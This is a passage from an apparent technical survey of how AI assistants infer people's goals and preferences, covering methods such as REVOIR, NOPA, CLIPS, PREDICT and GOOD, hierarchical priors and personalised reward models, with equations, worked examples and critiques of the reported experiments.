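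REVOIR also accounts for the chance that the user will correct a wrong action. When such corrections were available in a question-answering test, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, while the other methods in that comparison needed more. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had other users' preferences as examples. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. All users in these tests were simulated, although REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the simulator.

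REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose four recipes are equally likely and each yes-or-no answer rules out half of them. Fetching the right item earns +1, fetching the wrong one earns −1, and fetching nothing earns 0. Without any answers, the assistant does best to fetch nothing. After one answer, it would have an even chance of being right, so fetching an item would also be worth 0. The first question seems to gain nothing, so the assistant doesn't ask it. With two answers, the assistant would know the recipe and earn 1 minus the penalty for asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. REVOIR is also not designed for tasks where the person and the assistant both act, or where the assistant does part of the task before asking all its questions, as in Shah's example of making the pie crust before asking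 about the filling.

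## How can an assistant infer goals that nobody listed in advance?

REVOIR can weigh only the intents that its language model suggests. If a customer wants an omelette and the model suggests two cakes and a loaf of bread, REVOIR will calculate the value of its questions from the wrong list. Other methods for goals that nobody has listed run the same risk, because most of them share one design:

1. Propose a few goals that fit what the person has just done or said.
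2. Score each one by how well it explains all the evidence so far.
3. Drop the ones that explain it badly.
4. Propose more as new evidence arrives.

The proposer can be fast and somewhat inaccurate because the scoring step catches many of its mistakes. It suggests only a handful of goals, so the assistant can score each one thoroughly. For example, an assistant that has seen a customer take ten refrigerated items might propose an omelette, a quiche and a cheesecake, then calculate how likely someone making each dish would be to take those items.

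A proposer will suggest some goals more readily than others, so the score has to correct for this. In the standard method, a candidate goal $g$ gets the weight

$$w(g)=\frac{P(g)\,P(\text{evidence}\mid g)}{q(g\mid\text{evidence})}$$

where the numerator comes from Bayes' rule and $q$ is the probability that the proposer suggests $g$. Suppose customers want omelettes and quiches equally often and both explain the purchases equally well, but the proposer suggests omelettes three times as often. There will be about three omelettes among the candidates for every quiche, each with a third of the weight, so the two goals end up level. The correction does nothing for a goal that the proposer never suggests.

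### Early versions: a planning program and a household helper

In *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues (2017) inferred where a moving person, car or drone was heading. They used a *probabilistic program*, which makes random choices as it runs. Theirs picks a destination on a map, runs a path planner to get there, and outputs the positions an observer would see along the way. The program describes the planning, and the goal is just a point on the map. Davidson and colleagues later wrote the goals themselves as programs.

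The planner makes thousands of random choices, so calculating the probability of any one path is impractical. The simpler of their two algorithms avoids the calculation. It proposes a new destination, runs the planner again to get a new path, and compares the new path with the old one. Because the planner itself generates both paths, their unknown probabilities cancel. If all destinations are equally likely beforehand and the proposals favour none of them, the algorithm accepts the new destination with probability

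$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(\text{observed positions}\mid\text{new path})}{P(\text{observed positions}\mid\text{old path})}\right)$$

When a new path explains the observations half as well as the old one, the algorithm accepts it half of the time. Over many rounds, the share of time the algorithm spends at each destination approximates the probability that Bayes' rule would give that destination.

In one example, a simulated drone flew past an enclosure with an opening at the bottom. The algorithm inferred that the drone's goal was probably outside, since a drone headed inside would have used the opening. When the researchers blocked the opening, the same flight path made sense for a drone headed inside, and a goal inside became fairly probable.

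*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to make the proposals. Its helper works in a simulated apartment alongside a main agent controlled by a planning program or a person. A goal is a list of objects and where they belong, such as three plates, three forks and three wine glasses on the kitchen table. The five types of task, which include setting the table and stocking the fridge, together allow 661 goals.

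The network compares the apartment now with how it was at the start, and proposes 20 goals. For each goal, a planner predicts the main agent's next 15 steps. If the agent does something not in the predicted plan, the helper drops that goal. When no goals remain, or 15 steps have passed, the network proposes 20 more. In one episode, the agent walked towards the dishwasher, so the helper dropped goals that involved the apples and salmon nearby. Once the agent had picked up a fork, the helper was confident that the agent was setting a table, and went to fetch a plate.

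The helper doesn't have to settle on one goal before it acts. It considers small steps, such as getting a plate onto a table, and gives each step $e$ the value

$$V(e)=p(e)\,\max\big(L_M(e)-L_H(e),\,0\big)-L_H(e)-\text{disturbance}$$

$p(e)$ is the share of the surviving proposals that require the step, and $L_M$ and $L_H$ are the number of moves the main agent and the helper would each need to complete it. The last term penalises moving things from where they started. Suppose the main agent would need 30 moves to fetch a plate and the helper would need 10. If 18 of the 20 proposals involve the plate, fetching it is worth 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 before the penalty. If only eight do, it is worth −2, and the helper does better to wait. When the proposals involve the same plates but put them on different tables, the helper can hand the plates to the main agent.

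Puig and colleagues tested NOPA on 100 tasks in two apartments that the network had not seen in training. A helper that knew the goal made the main agent 2.29 times as fast, and NOPA gave the largest speedup of the helpers that had to infer it. NOPA was much worse at inferring goals when the proposals were random, and it helped less when it accepted the network's proposals without checking them against a plan. Ten people then controlled the main agent in 40 trials, and NOPA again did better than the two other helpers tested.

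The network can propose combinations of objects that were not in its training data, but only from a fixed vocabulary of 136 relations between objects and places. It could not propose arranging flowers if none of those relations included flowers. The filter also eliminates a proposal after a single unexpected move, so if a person walks off to look out of the window, the assistant could lose the right goal until the network happens to propose it again. Puig and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing several proposals to have the same goal but different plans.

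### Do people infer goals this way?

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang et al., 2024) compared a propose-and-filter model's guesses with people's in a game called Block Words. Participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which word the person was spelling. The answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities.

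Like autocomplete, the proposer uses statistics about which letters follow one another to complete a tower, usually the one the person has just built. When the tower reads "ink", it may suggest "pink". If the person then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" still completes the tower but no longer makes sense as a goal, because the T has to come off again before the P can move. The model detects this by simulating how someone spelling "pink" would plan and scoring the observed moves with the Boltzmann model. After each move, a method called a *particle filter* adds new proposals, updates the weights of the old ones, and randomly keeps a fixed number, favouring those with higher weights.

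Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also varied the proposer. The table shows the average probability that each version gave to the true word.

| Proposer | Proposals only, 2 candidates | Proposals only, 50 candidates | With scoring, 2 candidates | With scoring, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes any tower | 0.067 | 0.070 | 0.115 | 0.160 |
| Completes the latest tower | 0.141 | 0.134 | 0.163 | 0.176 |

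With 50 candidates, scoring more than doubled the weaker proposer's accuracy. With only two, using the better proposer helped more than scoring did, since the better proposer reached 0.141 without scoring and the weaker one reached 0.115 with it.

On a scale where 1 means identical, the full model's guesses overlapped with those of the 100 participants by 0.33 to 0.36. Exact Bayesian inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposals alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. The guesses of two random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44. The differences between models are small, and the researchers had tuned the model's settings to match the same participants. They also excluded 175 of the 800 sets of responses, from participants who never changed their guesses or never removed any. Stronger evidence comes from scenarios like "pink", where people were considerably more accurate than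 the proposals alone, so they must have been checking their guesses against the moves.

An assistant doesn't need to copy people in every respect. When the first few moves suggested the wrong word, participants stuck with it longer than the model did when run with more candidates.

### Combining instructions with actions

People also reveal their goals by talking, often ambiguously. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that interprets words and actions together. It assumes that the person has a plan $\pi$ for both parties, carries out their own part, and sometimes mentions a few of the planned actions aloud. If $g$ is the goal, $a^H_t$ the person's action and $u_t$ their words at step $t$, the belief is proportional to

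$$P(g,\pi)\prod_t P(a^H_t\mid s_t,\pi)\,P(u_t\mid s_t,\pi)$$

A language model supplies the last factor by estimating how likely someone with that plan would be to phrase the request that way. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when there are three. Any of them would match the request, but only one fits a sensible plan for getting the gem the person is moving towards. In another example, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and CLIPS fetches three of each.

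CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the product. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still for ten steps could mistake its own inaction for part of the person's plan and conclude that the person wanted something that required no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with keys, doors and four gems, and on 25 household problems. They also asked 100 people to solve 15 of the puzzles each.

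| Method | Probability given to the true gem | Plan length, gems | Probability given to the true household goal | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | – | – | – |

Plan lengths are relative to CLIPS. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, received one picture and no worked examples, so its score is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

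CLIPS scores candidate goals but does not propose them. In the experiments, it calculated a probability for every goal on a fixed list of at most 12. It then chose actions by QMDP, so it never acted just to gain information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that language models could propose candidates when a full list would be too long, and later systems did this.

### Goals in ordinary sentences

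A language model can propose a goal in ordinary words, so the designer no longer needs a vocabulary of objects and places. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) uses this to infer preferences from examples of a person's own work, such as emails. It first does the task itself, following the preferences it has inferred so far. It then compares the result with the person's version, uses a language model to infer which preferences would explain the difference, and tries again, up to three times.

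PREDICT then breaks each preference into components. For example, "Write as if the events could happen, with emojis" becomes "use conditional expressions" and "use emojis". It scores each component against several of the person's examples, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms), and drops the component if its average score is below 0.25. If the person never uses emojis, PREDICT can drop that component and keep the other. Ten components can combine in 1,024 ways, so the system can learn something about many possible writers from a few examples.

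The next table shows how well the writing matched the true preferences on the same scale from −2 to +2. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | −1.49 ± 0.15 | −1.07 ± 0.17 |
| PREDICT without components | 0.81 ± 0.13 | 1.09 ± 0.28 |
| PREDICT | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 1.10 ± 0.10 |
| Past examples in the prompt | 1.07 ± 0.22 | 1.11 ± 0.17 |
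| PREDICT plus past examples | 1.32 ± 0.20 | 1.64 ± 0.14 |
| True preferences | 1.68 ± 0.07 | 1.84 ± 0.04 |

Breaking preferences into components made the results steadier but not better on average. The method had trouble inferring formats. When someone wanted tweet-style summaries, it inferred hashtags, emojis and attention-grabbing phrases, which are typical of tweets but not enough to make a text read like one. Showing the model the person's past summaries worked better for strongly structured formats such as screenplays. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also used GPT-4o both to infer the preferences and to play the writers, and a model may recognise preferences more easily in its own writing than in a person's.

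*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applied proposing and filtering to conversation, using the first version of a method called GOOD ("goals from open-ended dialogue"). To score a goal such as "I want cocoa", GOOD prompted a language model to role-play as someone who wanted cocoa, then calculated the probability the model assigned to the customer's actual words.

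GOOD checks for missing goals by including an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model role-plays as a person with no particular goal. Suppose the list contains cocoa and noodles and the customer asks for "something refreshing". If the model assigns those words a higher probability for a person with no particular goal than for someone who wants cocoa or noodles, GOOD proposes new goals. Bobu and colleagues built a robot that used a similar test. It inferred that its model was wrong when random behaviour explained a person's movements better than any of its hypotheses. GOOD has the same weakness as the robot, because a wrong goal can still explain the customer's words better than the unspecified one.

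In shopping and household tests with simulated users, human raters found no significant difference between this version of GOOD and a baseline that simply read the whole conversation. In the shopping test, GOOD did better when a language model rated the same results.

### From one goal to a changing set

The 2026 version of GOOD includes a formal framework, the *Open-Universe Assistance Game*, which Ma and colleagues adapted from a kind of POMDP in which the agent doesn't know in advance how many objects exist. In an ordinary assistance game, the state is $(s_t,\theta)$, and θ stays fixed. The open-universe game replaces θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change at each step, so the state becomes $(s_t,\{\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t,\dots\})$. A customer might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to "vanilla cake for 12", and later add "no dairy" and a favourite brand of flour.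 The transition function gives probabilities for both the next set of goals and the next state of the shopping cart.

The reward is the number of current goals that the state satisfies. If $G_t$ is the set of goals and $S_g$ the set of states that satisfy goal $g$, then

$$r(s,G_t)=\sum_{g\in G_t}\mathbf{1}[s\in S_g]$$

where each term is 1 if the state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. This is an additive reward again, with every weight equal to 1, so it can't express complements. If the customer's goals are "two wheels" and "a frame", the wheels alone earn half the reward, unless the assistant treats "a complete bicycle" as a single goal.

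Weighting goals equally can also favor an unsafe cart. Zoe, a simulated shopper in the tests, is allergic to nuts. Suppose her allergy and cake preferences become five goals: "no nuts", "lemon", "light", "not too sweet" and "tangy frosting". A cart that contains almonds but meets the other four goals scores 4, while a nut-free cart that misses "light" and "tangy frosting" scores 3. Splitting "no dairy" into "no milk" and "no butter" also doubles its weight, so breaking goals into components, as PREDICT does with preferences, would change which cart is best.

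In the grocery example, the assistant removes a goal once an item in the cart has satisfied it. That works for "buy flour" but not for "no dairy", because an empty cart already satisfies "no dairy" and the next item could violate it.

GOOD never calculates this reward. It gives a list of likely goals to a language model, which chooses the next action and may well treat an allergy as more important than frosting. Ma and colleagues say that exact inference in the game is intractable, and they don't claim that GOOD finds the best policy or converges on the right goals.

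### How GOOD ranks its candidates

Each candidate in the 2026 version is a whole set of goals, such as "vanilla cake for 12" together with "no dairy". Three modules maintain the candidates:

- The **proposal module** adds new sets, or revises old ones, after each round of conversation. It can include goals that the person has only implied.
- The **removal module** deletes sets that have become unlikely or that the assistant has already achieved.
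- The **ranking module** estimates which of the remaining sets are likely enough to act on.

An action module then uses the ranking to show a language model which sets are likely and which are still doubtful, and the model either acts or continues the conversation.

In the simpler form of the ranking module, a language model just picks the likeliest set. In the other form, it compares two sets at a time and decides which fits the conversation better. The winner gets two points for a win and the loser two points for a loss. If both sets seem equally likely, each gets a smaller win, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets a smaller loss. With α as a set's win points plus 1 and β as its loss points plus 1, GOOD treats the true win rate as an unknown proportion with a Beta distribution, which has

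$$\text{mean}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}$$

The assistant can act on a set if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. A set that wins its first two comparisons has α = 5 and β = 1, so its mean is 0.83, which is too low. A third win raises the mean to 7/8, or 0.875, with a variance of 0.012, so the set passes. A set with one loss needs eight wins to pass. GOOD samples 30% of the possible pairs, so with 11 candidates each set takes part in three comparisons on average.

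A set can have a high win rate and still probably be wrong. Suppose one of the 11 sets has a probability of 0.10 and the others 0.09 each. If the language model always picks the likelier set, the first set wins every comparison and passes after three, even though it has a 90% chance of being wrong. Counting a loss for both sets when neither fits gives some protection against a list of bad candidates, but only if the language model rates them as equally bad. The role-play version of GOOD at least compared each goal with having no goal.

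### The shopping, household and coding tests

Ma and colleagues tested the 2026 version with thirty simulated users, of whom ten were shopping, ten were in a simulated home, and ten wanted Python functions. They also used five problems from a set of reported software bugs. GPT-4o-mini played each user from a written profile. For example, one shopper chose dinner by tarot readings, and another user found a cluttered desk inspiring. They compared the 2026 version with an assistant that read the full conversation and one that read only a summary.

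Language models scored the conversation, the actions and the final result, which was a cart, a list of actions or code. In each of the four sets of tests, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the baselines on the final result, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The gaps were larger in the household and coding tests than in shopping, where many different carts would have suited the same profile.

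"At least one configuration" is a weak standard, because there were seven configurations of GOOD and only two baselines. If all nine were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top performer would be a GOOD configuration about 78% of the time in a given set of tests, and about 37% of the time in all four sets. The results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit or with very little.

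GOOD scored far higher than both baselines on interpretability, which measured whether a judge could trace each action to the system's stated beliefs about the goal. The scoring rules explicitly penalised systems that displayed no such beliefs, and neither baseline displayed any, so the large gap follows from the design of the test, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A readable list of goals could still be useful, since a customer could spot a wrong goal such as "contains almonds" and object, but the tests did not measure whether people would catch such errors.

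Human raters mostly agreed with the language-model judges about which methods were better. Their scores for the final cart or actions correlated with the judges' scores at 0.99 in part of the shopping test and 0.85 in part of the household test. This is some evidence that the judges' scores are reliable, though the raters used simplified rules and shorter profiles.

Each simulated user also followed the same profile throughout. Some of the coding profiles contained a complete specification from the start, including what the function should do with invalid input. The tests therefore show how well GOOD discovers goals as a user gradually reveals them. They provide little evidence about how well it handles a user's change of mind, which is the main thing the new framework adds.

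### Is proposing the right goal the bottleneck?

Ma and colleagues also tested the ranking methods separately, on 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each. In one version, the 20 candidates were four rephrasings of each option, so they always included the right answer. In the other, a language model wrote ten candidates from the question, and the right answer could be missing. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over three runs. Where there are two figures, the first is for GPT-5.4-mini and the second is for GPT-4.1-mini.

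| Method | Right answer among the candidates | No guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ranking | 100% | 33.3% |
| Prompting for the likeliest candidate | 58.9%, 63.3% | 32.2%, 34.4% |
| Prompting for a probability for each candidate | 61.1%, 55.6% | 26.7%, 33.3% |
| Answering from the full question | – | 36.7% |
| Answering from a summary | – | 33.3% |

Pairwise ranking had an advantage of at least 36 percentage points when the list was guaranteed to include the right answer. Without that guarantee, answering the question directly did slightly better, by an average of one question in 30. The most natural explanation is that the generated candidates usually didn't include the right answer, so better ranking couldn't select it.

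That explanation doesn't fully account for the scores. If the right answer had been on the list for only a third of the questions, a prompting method that finds a listed answer about 60% of the time should have scored around 20%, but most scored over 30%. Perhaps the model listed the right answer mainly for easy questions, which every method could then answer. Or perhaps it listed the right answer more often than that, and the pairwise method failed to recognise it. Multiple-choice questions are also an indirect test, because their correct answers don't depend on what anyone wants.

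Even so, proposing the right goal seems to be the harder half of the problem. NOPA inferred goals much less well without its trained proposer. In Block Words, the weaker proposer nearly caught up when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed it 50 candidates, but the goal was always one of at most 807 words. No comparable list exists of what a customer might want from a cake. If a language model proposes only cakes when the person is making an omelette, asking it for more candidates may just produce more kinds of cake.

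## How can knowledge of other people's preferences help with this person's?

A new customer has told the assistant nothing, but thousands of earlier customers may have shown it which goals to consider, how common each one is, and which wishes tend to go together. A *hierarchical prior* is the standard way to use such records. The assistant treats each person's reward parameters θ as a draw from a distribution $p(\theta\mid\eta)$, where η describes how preferences vary across the population. It estimates η from many people, then updates on the new person's own behaviour $D$:

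$$P(\theta\mid D)\propto P(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\eta)$$

### A prior learned from other people

Suppose an assistant sometimes offers, unasked, to reorder groceries. Its records show that 70% of users accept such offers 10% of the time and the other 30% accept them 90% of the time. A new user refuses the first offer. The probability that this user belongs to the reluctant group rises from 0.7 to

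$$\frac{0.7\times0.9}{0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1}\approx0.955$$

so the predicted chance that they accept the next offer is 0.955 × 0.1 + 0.045 × 0.9, or about 14%. An assistant that knew nothing about other users might start with a uniform prior over the acceptance rate. After the same refusal, it would predict 33%.

The lower figure is right on average, but much too low for an enthusiastic user who happened to be busy. Suppose an accepted offer is worth 1 and a refused one is worth −1/3. An offer is then worth making if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The assistant with the hierarchical prior makes the first offer, at 34%, and stops after the refusal, whereas with the uniform prior it would have tried again. Two acceptances would have raised its prediction to 74%, but it never sees them unless it also counts what another offer would reveal. One in ten enthusiastic users, or 3% of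 all users, loses the feature this way.

Someone who accepts half of all offers fits neither group, so the two-group prior gives that rate zero probability. Each acceptance multiplies the odds of the enthusiastic group by nine, and each refusal divides them by nine. After 100 offers, the numbers of acceptances and refusals will typically differ by about eight by chance, which is enough to make the assistant almost certain of one of the two rates, 10% or 90%. A safer prior would give some probability to rates that no earlier group had.

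### What one shared reward loses

Most reward models for language models pool everyone's comparisons and learn one score for each response, without placing a person within a population. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal reply and another prefers a casual one. The pooled model scores the two replies about equally, which suits neither user.

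In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering, their mood, or the instructions they received. They prove that a pooled Boltzmann model ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the others.

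Suppose 60% of people rank three options A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of those against A and all of those against C, for an average of 70%, so the model ranks B first although most people prefer A. Without C in the data, A would rank first. A's supporters could also put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%.

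Borda count also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one option to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of them don't need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility by reading about it and 20% gain 10, including it adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average. But four out of five comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average utilities from such comparisons. They add that giving less weight to extreme preferences is sometimes desirable, since catering to the people who hold them could be dangerous.

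Their alternative, *distributional preference learning*, gives each option a range of values instead of a single score. In one version, each option has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that a random person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without giving the model the criterion each rater had used. The jailbreak rate in the table is how often the reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The distributional model is a second version that gives a probability to each of several possible scores.

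| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| … ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by nearly their worst plausible score, which penalises a response that one group of raters would strongly reject. The distribution alone did not help. The version with means and standard deviations also detected the hidden context. From the text, it could explain 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

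This kind of caution is better suited to safety than to matching a person's tastes. The model can learn that people disagree about formal replies, but not whether the current user likes them. It also treats the values of different options as independent, so it can't represent how liking one option relates to liking another. Pooling pairwise data across people would hide most of those relationships anyway.

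### Inferring a type from a few comparisons

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a hidden variable $z$ for the kind of person who is answering. One network, the encoder, reads a few comparisons from a user and produces a distribution $q(z)$. A second network predicts a reward $r(s,z)$ that depends on both the response and the user. Training maximises

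$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(y\mid s_A,s_B,z)\big]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

where $y$ records which of two responses the user preferred. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second keeps the inferred type close to the population prior $p(z)$ unless the user's answers justify moving away. Nobody has to define the types in advance.

The table shows how often reward models based on GPT-2, an early language model, correctly predicted a user's choice. In the pets data, two simulated users agreed on the best and worst of four animals but not on the middle two. The other users each judged responses by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty.

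| Reward model | Pets, all pairs | Pets, disputed pairs | Two users | Four users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 94.9% | 63.3% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Distributional | 95.0% | 70.6% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| Hidden type | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

The pooled model does no better than chance with the two users largely because Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the users agreed. In the full pets data, which kept such pairs, pooling lowered accuracy by only five percentage points. The hidden-type model still beat the others when a quarter of the user's answers were flipped at random. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number of questions it needed.

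Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, instead represent each person $i$ by weights on a shared set of learned reward functions, $r_i=\sum_k w_{i,k}\,\phi_k$. Their system learns starting weights that can be fitted to many different people with a few adjustments, based on a few comparisons. During training, it adapts these weights to each user with some of that user's comparisons, tests the result on the rest, and then improves the shared starting weights. Minimising average error would favour the majority, so they give extra weight to users whose preferences are hard to learn. They report better accuracy than earlier methods and more consistent results across users. The extra weighting directly addresses the problem of atypical people, but it can help only if similar people appear in the training data.

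*PerSPL* (2026) addresses the shortage of comparisons by adding responses that nobody has labelled. The system predicts which of them each user would prefer, then trains on its own predictions as well as the real answers. If it has misjudged an unusual user, training on those predictions could reinforce the mistake.

### Borrowing from twenty real people

The users in Poddar and colleagues' language tests were artificial. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) asked 20 real people to judge the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. On average, two participants agreed on 62% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Individual choices matched the majority's about 70% of the time, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would still be wrong about 30% of the time.

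When thirteen of the participants explained their choices on the most disputed pairs, four themes recurred: the amount of imagery, readability versus polish, simplicity versus completeness, and light versus dark colours. People differed in which side they took and in which themes they cared about. Two participants both liked imagery and polish, but one wanted simple screens and the other wanted complete ones, so knowing one of a person's preferences gave only partial information about the rest.

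Peng and colleagues represent a new user as a weighted mixture of the 20 earlier participants. The system sets the weights from the user's answers to eight comparisons, which it chooses as the answers come in. To predict a choice between two new screens, it finds similar-looking pairs in the dataset and combines the earlier participants' choices according to those weights. A short questionnaire can be enough because the system only has to place the user among 20 known people, and five reliable yes-or-no answers could in principle identify one of them.

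In a study with 12 new users, participants preferred the resulting screens to those from every other method tested, including one that followed their own written descriptions of what they liked. The sample is small, but the comparison is demanding. If no mixture of the 20 matched a user's taste, that user would still have the same problem as the person who accepts half of all offers.

### Preferences that change with context

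Preferences also vary with circumstances. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) considers a ridesharing platform whose drivers don't always follow the recommended route. Suppose 60% of drivers take a 20-minute motorway and 40% take a 30-minute back road. A platform that predicts only the most common choice will estimate 20 minutes, although the average is 24.

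The model uses each road's features to predict a distribution over how costly drivers find that road. During training, it draws costs from this distribution, finds the best route for each draw, and adjusts the distribution to reduce the squared difference between how often simulated and observed drivers use each road. This requires only the share of drivers on each road, not individual trips. The platform can then simulate drivers in a new setting and assign drivers to riders to minimise the average cost in the worst 5% of cases.

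Hudson and colleagues measured the squared gap between the cost the platform expected and the true average. Their method reduced it by a factor of 1.6 to 25 compared with the leading alternatives that also planned for bad cases, and by a factor of 2.4 to 114 compared with a planner that knew drivers' true average preferences but ignored how they varied. Because the gap is squared, a 25-fold reduction means the error is about five times smaller. The alternatives also erred mostly towards early arrivals.

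All the drivers were synthetic, and a simple formula linked their preferences to the road features. The method also doesn't identify what any particular driver wants. For an assistant with one user, it would help by providing a better prior for each situation, such as a weekday commute or a holiday drive.

### Training on 1,000 simulated people

Real records are often private or don't exist yet. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 simulated personas instead. Their adult profiles came from a synthetic population based on US census statistics, and GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each. A simulated assistant offered help at various moments, and the simulated person said whether it was welcome and why. This produced about 100,000 training examples, labelled with five categories of preference: timing, priorities, autonomy, communication style and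 adaptation to context.

They trained a small language model on these examples. To adapt it to one user, they then used *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations without changing its weights. Each category has its own vector, calculated from responses the user rejected and what they asked for instead. Repeated complaints strengthen a vector. If the complaints stop, it weakens, and the assistant gradually returns to its population-level behaviour.

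The next table gives average results with simulated users. Timing is the share of moments when the assistant correctly chose to speak or stay silent, and quality is the user's rating from 0 to 1.

| Assistant | Timing | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained for this task | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Trained on responses alone | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Trained on responses and categories | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| … with recent interactions in the prompt | 0.84 | 0.72 |
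| … with weights retrained on user feedback | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| … with steering | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Much of the gain in timing may come from learning a better default about when to speak, since reversing every decision of the untrained model would have scored 0.86. In activities absent from training, steering's advantage over the population-level model was not statistically significant. Increasing the number of personas from 10 to 100 clearly helped, but timing and quality were slightly worse at 1,000. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the extra personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data.

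Thirty-four people compared pairs of responses to everyday scenes and chose the personalised one 62% of the time. But the system had not personalised the responses to these participants, so the result suggests that the responses were more appropriate in general, not that they suited each individual. In a second test, participants rated an assistant that adapted to their feedback higher than a fixed one on trust, comfort and satisfaction. Because the 34 people were split across three groups, Xuan and colleagues treat that result as descriptive.

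### Do simulated users differ in the way real people do?

One way to test whether personalisation matters is to give each user someone else's fitted parameters. With Poddar and colleagues' two artificial users, who disagree about every remaining pair, this would turn 75% accuracy into 25%. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tried the swap on XRec, a dataset of repeat users, with several personalised reward models, including the hidden-type method. The selected texts' scores changed by at most 0.0008 on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Perhaps those users wanted similar things, or perhaps the methods or the measure missed the differences. Either way, high accuracy on artificial users with opposite preferences doesn't show that a method will help real users. Researchers still rely on artificial users, and the two-user and four-user datasets are two of the three benchmarks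 in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026).

Personas have richer preferences than these artificial users, but their behaviour depends heavily on the model that plays them, so the different simulators can't all be good substitutes for the same population. When Xuan and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Llama-3.1-70B as the simulated user, the same assistant's timing score fell from 0.88 to 0.40, while its quality rating rose slightly. With Claude Sonnet 4, timing fell to 0.55 and quality fell from 0.92 to 0.62.

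Five human raters found 92% of a sample of the generated preferences at least borderline usable. That shows the preferences are plausible individually, but a hierarchical prior depends on how they vary from person to person and which ones occur together. Researchers could test this more directly with Peng and colleagues' data by having simulated users judge the same 600 pairs of screens, then checking whether they disagree with each other as often as the 20 real participants did, and about the same things.

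## What should an assistant ask, and do language-model assistants ask it?

Other people's data can give an assistant a prior, but only the user's own behaviour and answers can show what they want. Each question takes some of the user's time. An assistant can choose the question whose answer would most reduce its uncertainty or the one whose answer would most improve what it does next, and these are often different questions.

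### Uncertainty that no decision depends on

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, $H(\theta)=-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\log_2 P(\theta)$, in bits. Four equally likely goals have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a known goal has none. The *expected information gain* of a question $q$ is the entropy that the answer $y$ will remove on average:

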